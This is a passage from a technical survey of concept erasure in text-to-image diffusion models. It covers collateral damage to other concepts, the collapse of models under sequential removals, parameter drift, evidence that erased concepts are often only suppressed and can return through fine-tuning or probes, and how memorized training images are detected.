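ESD's loss covers only the target's name, so it does nothing to prevent damage to other concepts. Many later methods add a term that protects them, but the developer has to choose which concepts to include, and a model can generate far more than anyone can list.

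Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, removed "Van Gogh" from a model with SalUn, a method that trains only the weights most important to the target. They also retrained the model on 20 kinds of object to protect them. In their sample pictures, those objects survived, but other styles, such as "Ink Art", and ordinary scenes, such as a kitchen, got visibly worse. A few samples aren't enough to tell how common this damage is, but they are a good reason to test an edited model on concepts that its training didn't protect.

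### ESD on ten kinds of object

Gandikota and colleagues trained ten models with ESD-u, each to remove one of ten easily recognized object classes. They generated 500 images of every class with every model and ran a standard image classifier on the results. These are the percentages of images in which the classifier recognized the right object, for seven of the ten classes:

| Class removed | Removed class, before → after | Other nine classes, before → after |
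|---|---|---|
| French horn | 99.6 → 0.4 | 75.8 → 49.4 |
| Garbage truck | 85.4 → 10.4 | 77.4 → 51.5 |
| Cassette player | 15.6 → 0.6 | 85.1 → 64.5 |
| English springer | 92.5 → 6.2 | 76.6 → 62.6 |
| Parachute | 98.0 → 23.8 | 76.0 → 65.4 |
| Golf ball | 97.4 → 5.8 | 76.1 → 65.6 |
| Church | 73.8 → 54.2 | 78.7 → 71.6 |
| Average of all ten | 78.2 → 12.6 | 78.2 → 63.2 |

On average, the model lost about a fifth of its ability to draw nine unrelated classes. "French horn" was removed most completely, and removing it also did the most damage to other classes. "Church" was removed least completely and did the least damage. After that edit, the model still drew church buildings, but without crosses. Similarly, removing "parachute" sometimes removed only the ribs of the canopy.

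The damage from a thorough removal varies, though. "Golf ball" disappeared almost as completely as "French horn", but the other classes lost 10.5 points instead of 26.4. Similarity of meaning doesn't explain much here either, since a fish, a spaniel and a petrol pump are not closely related. A more likely reason is that ESD-u trains the layers outside cross-attention, which help generate every image.

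Increasing the removal strength $\eta$ makes the trade-off steeper. Gandikota and colleagues removed nudity at three strengths and tested each model on the same ten classes, with 1,000 images per class. The table also gives FID (lower is better) on everyday captions, which was 14.50 for the unedited model.

| $\eta$ | Nudity removed | Loss of accuracy on objects | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% | 13.68 |
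| 3 | 88% | 14% | 17.27 |
| 10 | 92% | 34% | not reported |

Going from the weakest setting to the strongest reduced nudity by another 9 points and made the damage to objects almost five times as large.

The first row also shows how an average quality score can miss damage. FID improved even though the model had become worse at drawing objects. The CLIP score was no more informative. It fell from 0.1592 to 0.1585 at $\eta=1$ and was 0.1586 at $\eta=3$, where the loss on objects had doubled. Gandikota and colleagues give no FID for the ten object models, whose losses were mostly larger.

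### Concept erosion

Lyu and colleagues distinguish two degrees of damage. In the milder form, pictures of untargeted concepts change but still match the prompt. In the more severe form, which they call concept erosion, the changes grow into catastrophic forgetting, a large unintended loss of other abilities. They expected erosion to get worse with more targets, and tested this by removing Snoopy, then Snoopy and Mickey Mouse, then Snoopy, Mickey Mouse and SpongeBob.

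Pikachu was not one of the concepts targeted for removal. The table shows how often CLIP matched images requested as Pikachu to the replacement concept, and how much those images differed from the original model's Pikachu images, as measured by FID. The last column is the usual FID on 30,000 everyday captions.

| Characters removed | Pikachu lost, ESD | Change in Pikachu images, ESD | Change in Pikachu images, SPM | FID on everyday captions, ESD |
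|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | – | – | 13.24 |
| Snoopy | 12.6% | 72.2 | 18.6 | 13.68 |
| Snoopy, Mickey | 28.3% | 114.3 | 26.7 | 13.69 |
| Snoopy, Mickey, SpongeBob | 43.6% | 137.2 | 33.2 | 13.46 |

After ESD removed three other concepts, more than two in five Pikachu pictures no longer counted as Pikachu, although FID on everyday captions was within 0.3 of its original value. With SPM, the share of lost Pikachu pictures never rose above 1.3%, but SPM also removed the three targets much less thoroughly.

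Erosion doesn't always grow so steadily. With Concept Ablation, the damage to Pikachu levelled off after the second removal, and pictures of dogs became closer to the originals, with the distance falling from 96 to 67. Selective Amnesia, a 2023 method that adapts techniques for keeping neural networks from losing old skills as they learn new ones, had the worst results. Its pictures of legislators, who have little in common with cartoon characters, went from a distance of 47 after one removal to 185 after three.

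Lyu and colleagues also removed 20 Disney characters, but for this test they show only sample pictures, not scores. ESD's pictures of quite different subjects gradually turned into similar, almost empty backgrounds, as one would expect from a method that trains the model towards and beyond its output for the empty prompt. The subjects in SPM's pictures remained recognizable.

It isn't always obvious what counts as damage. An SPM trained to remove Mickey Mouse also alters Minnie Mouse, who has the same round black ears. A rights holder might welcome that, and Lyu and colleagues leave open whether it is a flaw.

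### Damage to close relatives

The Holistic Unlearning Benchmark tests the neighbourhood of each target directly. For each of their 33 targets, Moon and colleagues selected the 100 dictionary words that CLIP rated closest to it, and generated ten images of each. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the averages over all types of target were:

| Method | Target still drawn | Nearby concepts still drawn | FID on everyday captions |
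|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 64.9% | 59.2% | 13.2 |
| UCE | 25.0% | 53.5% | 13.8 |
| Concept Ablation | 30.1% | 52.8% | 14.2 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 22.8% | 50.2% | 16.6 |
| Receler | 8.6% | 31.6% | 15.2 |
| MACE | 14.8% | 30.6% | 15.3 |
| ESD | 14.3% | 26.0% | 14.5 |
| Selective Amnesia | 17.3% | 13.1% | 32.6 |

All the methods in the table show a trade-off between removing the target and preserving nearby concepts. Those that kept at least half of the nearby concepts recognizable still drew the target in more than a fifth of images, and those that suppressed the target better lost about half of the nearby concepts or more. Receler, a 2024 method that uses an adapter and a mask, removed more of the target relative to the damage it caused than the other methods did.

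FID again does not reflect much of this damage. After MACE removed celebrities, the edited model's average FID was 12.98, slightly better than the unedited model's 13.20, but the share of nearby concepts it could draw fell by half, from 48.2% to 24.1%.

In one case from the benchmark, removing Pikachu made the model worse at drawing bananas and lemons. The unedited model drew a recognizable banana in eight of ten attempts. After the removal, the count was two for ESD, one for Receler, four for MACE and six for UCE. In Moon and colleagues' sample pictures, MACE still drew the shape of a banana but got the colour wrong. They conclude that the edit had removed colour features along with the character. Ten images per word is a small sample, but it shows a side effect that would be hard to predict, since a list of concepts to protect when removing a cartoon character would probably not include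 fruit.

Removing a concept can also damage how the model draws other things named in the same prompt. A request for Mickey Mouse on a bicycle should still produce a bicycle. Moon and colleagues checked how many of the other objects in such prompts appeared, and several methods did better than the unedited model. After Concept Ablation, 60.1% of these objects appeared, compared with 56.4% before the edit, perhaps because the model had one fewer thing to fit into the picture. After Receler, only 49.7% appeared.

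UCE had the best average across nine rankings, followed by Receler. But UCE barely reduced unsafe content, which appeared in 60.3% of its images, compared with 64.7% for the unedited model. It would therefore be of little use to a developer who wants to remove nudity.

### Removing concepts one after another

In practice, removal requests arrive over time. A developer may remove one artist in March, then remove another from the edited model in June. Lee and colleagues studied this situation, which they call continual unlearning, with sequences of 12 styles and 12 objects.

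They used a version of Stable Diffusion that the makers of the UnlearnCanvas benchmark had fine-tuned to draw 60 styles and 20 objects. Before any removal, classifiers recognized each of these in more than 98% of its images, so later failures are almost certainly due to the edits. Another 12 styles and 8 objects were never targets and served only to measure retention. After every request, Lee and colleagues computed three scores:

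- **Unlearning accuracy** is the share of images requested in a removed concept in which the classifier doesn't find that concept.
- **In-domain retention accuracy** is the share of images in which the classifier still finds an untouched concept of the same kind, such as another style when the targets are styles.
- **Cross-domain retention accuracy** is the same for concepts of the other kind, such as objects when the targets are styles.

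After the first removal, Concept Ablation scored well on unlearning accuracy and both kinds of retention. Unlearning accuracy stayed high with further requests, but both kinds of retention dropped sharply within a few. By the twelfth request, the model could no longer produce a meaningful image. Its high unlearning accuracy no longer showed that removal had worked, because a meaningless image doesn't contain the removed concept either.

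Other methods and models fail in the same way. Sculpting Memory, a 2025 method designed for removing many concepts, lasted longer but had also collapsed by the twelfth concept. ESD collapsed on the larger SDXL model when Lee and colleagues used it to remove celebrities one by one.

The alternative is to go back to the original weights at each request and remove all the targets so far together. This preserved other concepts much better, but it takes more training because each new request repeats all the earlier removals. Lee and colleagues trained each model until it reached 99% unlearning accuracy and counted the steps. Removing six concepts in sequence took 2,100 steps. Starting afresh took 300 steps for the first concept, 400 for the first two, and so on up to 2,100 for all six, for a total of 5,600 over the six requests. The gap widens with each further request.

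### Does parameter drift explain the collapse?

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to parameter drift, the distance between the edited weights and the original ones. After one request, drift was about the same for both strategies. It then grew with every request when they removed concepts in sequence, but removing six concepts at once moved the weights about as far as removing one.

The number of training steps can't explain why the sequential model drifted much further from the original, because both six-concept models in the comparison above had trained for 2,100 steps. Lee and colleagues don't know why joint removal stays so close to the original. Part of the reason may be that Concept Ablation takes its training target from the network it is editing. In sequential removal, that network has been edited nine times by the tenth request, and any errors in it become part of the next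 target.

A short derivation connects drift to damage. Let $L$ be the ordinary diffusion loss on the concepts to keep, and let $\Delta=\theta-\theta^*$ be the change in the weights. A Taylor expansion around the original weights gives

$$L(\theta)\approx L(\theta^*)+g^{T}\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{T}H\Delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $L$ at $\theta^*$, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how quickly the gradient changes. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of each term and leads to

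$$|L(\theta)-L(\theta^*)|\le\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert+\tfrac12\lVert H\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

Doubling the drift doubles the first term on the right and quadruples the second. Training left the original model near a minimum of the loss, so $g$ should be small.

This explanation of the collapse is incomplete because the inequality only sets an upper limit on the damage. It implies that a model that stays close to the original will keep its abilities, but a model that moves far away may keep them too, since some changes to the weights may be harmless.

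The approximation is also least accurate where the collapse happens. Lee and colleagues estimated the curvature by moving the weights in random directions and measuring how much the gradient changed. The curvature was tiny close to the original weights but increased with distance. If it had stayed tiny, the formula would allow considerable drift with little harm. The damage must therefore come mostly from the region far from the original weights, which an expansion around them doesn't describe. Removal training may also push the weights in directions that are more harmful than random ones.

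Drift is a single number for the whole model, so it can't explain why some concepts fail before others. When Lee and colleagues removed concepts one after another, removing styles damaged other styles more than it damaged objects.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) made a similar measurement, with a similar result, in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*. They removed 100 celebrities in sequence and tracked how much the edits changed the output of the value matrices for everyday captions. By the end, UCE had changed this output slightly less than their own method, CEASE, but its images were far worse. They warn that this measurement can't rank methods by the damage they do.

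The best evidence that drift matters is that retention improves in experiments that restrict it. Drift is probably part of the cause, but the direction of the changes matters as well as their size.

### Keeping the weights close to the original

Lee and colleagues tested several additions to existing removal methods. The simplest is a penalty on the size of each update:

$$L_{\text{removal}}+\lambda\,\lVert\theta-\theta_{n-1}\rVert_p^p$$

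Here $\theta_{n-1}$ stands for the weights after the previous request, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training tends to change few weights with $p=1$ and to spread smaller changes over many with $p=2$. The penalty measures distance from the previous model, not the original, so small updates can still add up over a long sequence of requests.

Selective fine-tuning updates only the few per cent of weights that matter most for the current removal. It scores each weight by multiplying its value by the gradient of the removal loss with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.

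Model merging removes each concept from a separate copy of the original model instead of removing them one after another. It keeps only the largest weight changes from each edit and averages the results. Each edited model is close to the original, so the average is too.

Merging many edits by averaging them weakens each one, and an edit stops working if its strength falls below a certain threshold. When Lee and colleagues gradually blended an edited model with the original, the target stayed recognizable in nearly all images up to a certain proportion of the edited weights and then abruptly vanished.

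All of these additions reduced drift and improved both kinds of retention, and merging did best overall. They helped much more with concepts of a different kind from the targets (objects when styles were removed, or styles when objects were removed) than with concepts of the same kind.

### Protecting the neighbours

To protect close relatives, Lee and colleagues restricted the direction of the update. A language model first lists concepts related to the target, and the program keeps those whose text embeddings are close to it. These embeddings become the columns of a matrix $C$. Before each update to the key and value matrices, the program removes the part of the gradient $g$ that would affect any of them:

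$$g'=(I-P)\,g,\qquad P=C(C^{T}C)^{-1}C^{T}$$

$P$ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the listed embeddings, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The remaining vector $g'$ is perpendicular to every listed embedding $r$, so $g'\cdot r=0$.

As a two-dimensional example, let the neighbour be $r=(1,0)$ and the target $c=(0.8,0.6)$, so their similarity is 0.8. An update in the direction $g=(0.8,0.6)$ affects the target with strength $g\cdot c=1$ and the neighbour with strength 0.8. Projecting out the neighbour's direction leaves $g'=(0,0.6)$, which doesn't affect the neighbour. Its effect on the target is $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, so removal needs an update nearly three times as large. Projection removes more of the update when the neighbour is closer to the target.

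In the sequences of 12 styles and 12 objects, gradient projection gave the best in-domain retention of any method tested. Selective fine-tuning and merging gave slightly better cross-domain retention when the targets were objects. Combining projection with one of the other additions improved the results further, and Lee and colleagues recommend starting with projection and selective fine-tuning. On SDXL, merging alone beat projection alone.

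Text embeddings are an imperfect guide to which concepts are at risk, according to George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*. Two prompts can have similar embeddings and still lead the model to quite different noise predictions. Their method, LACU, measures the distance between prompts $p$ and $q$ in the predictions themselves:

$$d(p,q)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_k,p,t_k)-\epsilon_\theta(z_k,q,t_k)\big\rVert_2^2$$

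The sum runs over $K$ noisy latents $z_k$ at random steps $t_k$, the same ones for both prompts.

LACU uses this distance twice. When the target is apples, a language model suggests several replacements for each prompt that keep the rest of the scene, and LACU trains the diffusion model towards the one with the smallest distance. A sliced apple on a cutting board might become a sliced red fruit on the same board, and an Apple logo on a laptop might become another company's logo. A fixed anchor such as "orange" would force a larger change in both cases. LACU also finds the concepts closest to the target and trains the diffusion model to keep drawing them as before. It repeats both searches at every request, because each edit changes the distances.

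George and colleagues found that most earlier methods collapsed after three to five sequential removals, while LACU remained stable over ten. When they chose better anchors, as Adaptive Guided Erasure does, but added no other protection for neighbouring concepts, the targets disappeared but retention still collapsed.

### A hundred removals in a row

Wu and colleagues ran a longer sequence, removing 100 celebrities one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4, always with "person" as the anchor. They then used a vision-language model to identify the people in the resulting pictures. The last column gives FID between the edited and original models' images for 1,000 everyday captions.

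| Method | Removed celebrities named | Other celebrities named | Change in everyday images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0% | 70.6% | – |
| ESD-x | 23.0% | 12.9% | 61.5 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.7 |
| Concept Ablation with gradient projection | 0.0% | 0.0% | 303.9 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0% | 0.3% | 47.5 |
| UCE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 241.4 |
| SPEED | 0.3% | 54.4% | 107.2 |
| CEASE | 3.5% | 65.9% | 46.2 |

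Most methods could no longer draw any of the celebrities, including the 100 they were supposed to keep. Everyday images are again a poor measure of this damage. Sculpting Memory and CEASE are almost level in the last column, but one can draw hardly any of the untargeted celebrities, while the other can draw nearly all that the original model could.

Gradient projection worked well over 12 removals but failed completely here. This sequence was eight times as long, and Wu and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps per celebrity, or 200,000 in total. Lee and colleagues' six-concept test with Concept Ablation needed only about 350 steps per concept. Projection might have lasted longer with less training per removal.

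The two methods at the bottom of the table calculate their edits directly, as UCE does, instead of training. SPEED, also from 2026, restricts each edit so that it has almost no effect on a list of concepts to keep. This protects the listed concepts, but the edits still disturb prompts outside the list, and the disturbances accumulate.

Wu and colleagues derived how this happens. Each edit removes one target and has rank one, so it has the form $\Delta_i=u_iv_i^{T}$. The vector $v_i$ determines how strongly a prompt activates the edit, and $u_i$ is the direction in which the edit then pushes the output. For an unlisted prompt with embedding $r$, the squared size of the total change after $N$ edits is

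$$\Big\lVert\sum_{i}\Delta_i r\Big\rVert^2=\sum_{i,j}(v_i\cdot r)\,(u_i\cdot u_j)\,(v_j\cdot r)$$

With 100 edits, this sum has 100 terms for single edits and 9,900 for pairs. Suppose each edit alone would shift the output by 1. The combined shift is 100 if all the shifts point the same way, but only $\sqrt{100}=10$ if they are perpendicular to one another, because the pair terms are then zero.

The shifts add up because the edits share an anchor. Every edit responds to some extent to the word "person", so any prompt whose embedding contains some of "person" activates all 100 edits at once. This also spoils earlier removals, because the model should draw a removed celebrity as an ordinary person, and if later edits damage "person", it produces noise instead. Lee and colleagues had seen a sign of this in Concept Ablation, where different targets with the same anchor produced very similar weight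 changes.

CEASE adds two constraints to SPEED. The first requires every edit to leave the output for the anchor unchanged. The second finds the main directions in which past edits have pushed the output. If those edits already affect the new target, it removes these directions from the new edit. The first constraint alone raised recognition of the other celebrities from 54.4% to 65.2%, and the second alone raised it to 63.7%. Using both gave 65.9%, so protecting the anchor, a single word, provides most of the benefit. Each removal takes about 13 seconds on an H100 GPU.

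CEASE's advantage over SPEED is smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder. There, CEASE left 34.2% of the removed celebrities recognizable, compared with 12.2% for SPEED. SPEED also kept slightly more of the other celebrities recognizable, 72.0% against 69.6%. However, CEASE made slightly smaller changes than SPEED to everyday images and to pictures of the celebrities it was supposed to keep.

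Some comparisons also seem to depend heavily on settings. After ESD, the removed celebrities were recognizable in 23.0% of images from version 1.4 but in 79.2% from version 1.5, although the two models are closely related. Wu and colleagues ran ESD with a fifth of the usual number of steps and ten times the usual learning rate, which may have made its results less stable. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested sequential removal on FLUX, where FlowErase-RL already had trouble with ten objects.

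## Whether a removed concept is gone or only suppressed

Researchers usually test removal by prompting the edited model with the concept's name and counting how often the concept appears. A low count can mean the concept is suppressed, so that prompts for it no longer work but the model could still draw it, or that it is deleted, so that the model is unlikely to produce it from any text embedding or partly formed image. The same question applies to memorized images, since a model can stop copying a photograph for one input and still copy it for another.

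Gandikota and colleagues wrote in 2023 that ESD, one of the two earliest methods, removes concepts permanently, so "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", and that the edited weights were safe to distribute. ESD's loss covers only one prompt, the concept's name, so it doesn't support this claim of deletion. Kumari and colleagues claimed only suppression for Concept Ablation, the other early method, writing that it stops a model from generating a target "given its text condition".

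### Harmless training can bring a concept back

People who download an open model often fine-tune it to add a new subject or style. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested whether removal survives this. They used seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds), or unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. They then fine-tuned each edited model for 1,000 steps on other subjects of the same kind. In the celebrity test, they used 250 pictures of ten other celebrities, chosen arbitrarily rather than to undo the edit.

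The table shows the percentage of the time that automatic judges found the removed concept before and after the extra training. EraseDiff and Scissorhands are two more fine-tuning methods.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
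| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

Harmless training almost completely undid ESD's removal of celebrities and objects. The same happened with celebrities on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the figure for ESD rose from 29.1% to 92.9%. Training undid less of the removal by MACE, which combines a calculated edit with LoRA training, and barely changed the results for UCE, which uses only a calculated edit. UCE's stable results on unsafe content are little evidence of lasting removal, because it had removed hardly any of that content.

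A model too damaged to draw anyone would also pass this test, and when Wu and colleagues used UCE to remove 100 celebrities in sequence, the model also lost the ones it was meant to keep. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they focused on settings where the models stayed useful after the removal, so damage probably isn't the main reason for UCE's result.

Removed objects occasionally appeared in images when the prompt hadn't asked for them. For example, one fine-tuned model drew an automobile when the prompt asked for an airplane. Such errors occurred in less than 1% of 2,000 prompts for every method, but a user would have no warning.

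Suriyakumar and colleagues look for an explanation in a much simpler model, whose noise prediction is one matrix times the noisy image, $Wx_t$. Suppose the concept occupies certain directions in image space, $P_C$ is the projection onto them, and the removal has made $P_CW=0$. The gradient of the ordinary training loss is $2\,\mathbb{E}[(Wx_t-\epsilon)x_t^T]$. In the erased directions the term with $W$ vanishes, and because the noise is independent of the picture, the rest simplifies to

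$$P_C\nabla_W L=-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,P_C$$

This isn't zero, so further training immediately starts to change the weights that the removal had cleared. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some return is inevitable whenever the new training overlaps even slightly with the erased directions. But those weights can change without the concept returning, because even a model that had never seen the concept would need them to recognize plain noise in the erased directions. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the derivation about whether the concept returns.

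Fine-tuning can bring back a removed concept even when the new training images don't resemble it. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, removed guns from Stable Diffusion and then taught the edited models to draw a particular dog from four pictures. With one common fine-tuning method, the share of test images showing guns rose from 2% to 24% in the model edited with ESD, from 8% to 10% with UCE, and from 22% to 24% with SPM. With two other fine-tuning methods, the ESD model's share rose only to 6% and 10%.

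Li and colleagues' method, SHACE, uses ESD's training target but does not edit the 30 cross-attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) whose outputs change least when people fine-tune the model. After fine-tuning, the share of images containing guns rose from 0% to 6%, compared with 0% to 34% when the edit could change every head.

Leaving 30 random heads unedited worked about as well on this measure, with a rise from 2% to 4%, so the careful selection may not be what makes the removal last. The selection did help against prompts designed to get past the removal. After fine-tuning, those prompts produced guns in 16% of images with the selected heads and 42% with random ones, but most of that gap existed before fine-tuning. Li and colleagues say that neither SHACE nor any similar method can guarantee that a concept will stay removed if someone later trains the model on pictures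 of it.

### Images of the concept can stay likely

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) looked for traces of removed concepts without changing the edited model's weights. They took existing pictures of a removed concept and estimated the starting noise from which the edited model would generate each one. They then measured how closely the model reproduced the picture and how ordinary the noise was. Generation normally starts from random noise, so if the concept had been deleted, only very unusual noise should lead to it.

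They summarized the second measurement as a ratio:

$$d=\frac{D(E,N)}{D(R,N)}$$

$E$ is the set of starting noises for pictures that show the removed concept, $R$ is the set for everyday photographs, and $N$ is a set of true random noise. $D$ is the distance between the likelihoods of two sets. A ratio near 1 means pictures of the concept are about as likely as everyday photographs, and a high ratio means they have become much less likely. In an example of what thorough removal would look like, the ratio is 43.

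No edited model came close to that. Across nine methods and six concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the ratio stayed below 2.5 and was about the same as before the edits. For churches, the ratio was 2.06 for the unedited model and between 1.78 and 2.17 for the edited ones. For Van Gogh, it was 1.76 before the edit and 1.77 after ESD. The edited models reproduced the pictures about as accurately as the original did.

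The models may not remember these pictures, because the starting noise has as many numbers as the latent and can carry much of the picture itself. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small squares and shuffled them. A model edited to remove churches could still roughly reproduce the result, although from less likely noise and with more errors. The model had surely never learned that scrambled picture, so being able to reproduce a picture doesn't prove that a model remembers it. A model trained without any churches would be a useful comparison, but the study doesn't include one. The results do show that these edits leave pictures of the concept about as likely as they were before, which contradicts the claim that the concept has been deleted.

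### Comparing methods with several probes

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, make a similar distinction between suppression and deletion. (This is not the Lu who led the work on MACE.) They distinguish guidance-based avoidance, where the edit steers the model away from the concept but leaves the model's knowledge of it in place, from destruction-based removal, where the edit makes the concept itself unlikely. They tested seven methods on ten kinds of object and three painting styles, again with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

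RECE repeats edits like UCE's for any text embeddings that still produce the target. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the target back, then trains against them. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the target more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent raises the training loss on the target, much like the simple method that Kumari and colleagues rejected because it harmed closely related concepts more.

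The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognized the removed concept. The last column instead gives the percentage for concepts that the edit should have kept. The probes test whether some text embedding still produces the removed concept, whether the edited model completes a picture after the original model has run the first 5 of 50 steps, and whether the concept appears when extra noise makes generation less predictable.

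| Method | Concept named in prompt | Some text embedding | Picture begun by original | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
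| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods look successful when the prompt names the concept, but their results differ clearly under the probes. UCE lasted best under further training but is the easiest to bypass with a different text embedding, so a durable removal can still be only suppression.

A model that passes one probe hasn't necessarily lost the concept, since methods that did well on one probe sometimes failed another. STEREO's figure rose from 3.2% to 21.2% when the original model ran the first ten steps instead of the first five. The task-vector model could still recognizably fill in a missing part of *The Starry Night*. In one example, extra noise brought back a church that gradient ascent and STEREO had removed, although searches for a prompt or text embedding that would do so had failed.

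In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared internal activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, in the original and edited models. They identified features of the concept that had weakened and tested whether strengthening them made the concept reappear. They covered 13 concepts and six removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Of the 67 combinations of concept and method they could test, 40 met their criterion for recovery, including 26 of 28 for objects and nudity but only 14 of 39 for styles, characters and logos.

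The count of 40 is generous because it takes the better result from two versions of the test, which gave 22 and 37 on their own. The signal that Shi and colleagues add also comes from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it, so they leave open how much the edited model itself had retained. In a new test on cats after UCE, they found the concept in 7 of 48 images, compared with none when they strengthened random features. In a small trial on FLUX, they found it in 11 of 48, compared with 8 for random features, which is too small a difference to conclude much about newer models.

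### What goes deeper, and what it costs

The training objective seems to matter most to whether a concept is gone or only suppressed. ESD and UCE change how the model responds to the concept's name, and other inputs can bypass that change. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method target the model's ability to draw the concept at all, and STEREO trains against many inputs that lead to it. These three methods resisted Lu and colleagues' probes far better than ESD and UCE did.

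These three edits also did the most damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognized in 52% to 60% of images, compared with 70% to 75% after the other four. This damage may explain some of their resistance, since a model that draws everything badly will also draw the removed concept badly. But it can't explain all of it. After gradient ascent, the model still drew unrelated concepts in about half of its images, while no probe in the table brought the target back in more than 3%.

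The best weights to train depend on the threat. Training the layers outside cross-attention, as ESD-u does, cut the share of images in which another text embedding brought the concept back from 65.9% to 31.8%. In this test it reduced performance on unrelated concepts by less than one point, although ESD-u did more damage to other painting styles in Gandikota and colleagues' comparison. ESD-u was also harder to reverse than ESD-x in most of Shi and colleagues' tests.

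When Suriyakumar and colleagues removed celebrities and Iron Man with ESD, editing the cross-attention layers provided most of the protection against the concepts returning during further fine-tuning. Editing all the weights helped only slightly more. They suspect that UCE's removals last because the method directly maps a name to a broader concept in those layers. No method in these studies has done well on both further training and the full set of probes while keeping unrelated concepts intact.

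### When suppression may be enough

A hosted service may not need to delete a concept completely. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and accepts only text prompts, users can't supply their own text embeddings, choose the starting noise or change activations. Rusanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes access to the weights. The company can also check prompts and finished images, and users can't switch those checks off as they could with Stable Diffusion's original filter.

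Even then, suppression has to work for every prompt users might type, including descriptions that avoid the concept's name. In the EMMA benchmark, such descriptions often brought objects back after ESD. Letting users upload a picture to complete, or fine-tune the model on their own photographs, gives them other ways to try to bring the concept back. The company can also undo a removal with its own updates, so it needs to repeat its tests after each one.

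A developer who publishes a model's weights can't control how others train it later. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible if a removed concept returns, the developer or the person whose harmless fine-tuning brought it back. With the methods tested so far, a developer can't guarantee that the concept won't return.

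## What a memorized image is inside the model

A memorized image is a single training picture, so it seems like a smaller target for removal than a concept. Some researchers have proposed that each memorized image depends on a handful of weights, which a developer could find and delete. In 2026, researchers tested this idea and recovered most of the supposedly deleted images.

### Verbatim copies and templates

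A diffusion model can reproduce a whole training image verbatim, or it can produce a template copy, which keeps the image's overall composition but varies some details. *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) described template copies. Many of the examples are pictures from online shops. In a series for the company Shaw Floors, only the carpet changes between pictures, and Stable Diffusion reproduces the scene with carpets of different colours.

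A model can produce a recognizable picture without having memorized it. When asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, Stable Diffusion draws him clearly, but *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports that the result was not close to any training photograph. In *SolidMark*, Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) use the term reconstructive memorization for outputs that repeat a person or object from the training data without copying the whole picture, which is closer to knowing a concept.

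### How researchers find memorized images

Most prompts produce a different picture for each random starting noise, but the prompt for a memorized image tends to produce nearly the same picture every time. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* used this difference to search Stable Diffusion for memorized images. The paper generated 500 pictures from each caption of the 350,000 most-duplicated training images and looked for groups of at least ten near-identical pictures. By a strict measure of pixel distance, 94 images were copies of training images, and inspection by eye raised the total to 109. More than half were photographs of a recognizable person, and most of the rest were products, logos or posters.

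That search took 175 million generated pictures. Webster found a much cheaper signal, which is that a memorized image is often already visible after a single denoising step, when other pictures are still a blur. The training objective explains why. For a noisy latent $z_t$ and a caption $c$, the noise prediction with the lowest average error is

$$\hat\epsilon=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\mathbb{E}[z_0\mid z_t,c]}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

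The term $\mathbb{E}[z_0\mid z_t,c]$ is the average of the clean latents that could have produced $z_t$ when noise was added, given the caption. For "a car", that average covers many different cars, and at the noisiest steps it is a blur. If a caption always came with the same picture in training, the average is that picture, and subtracting the predicted noise recovers it in one step.

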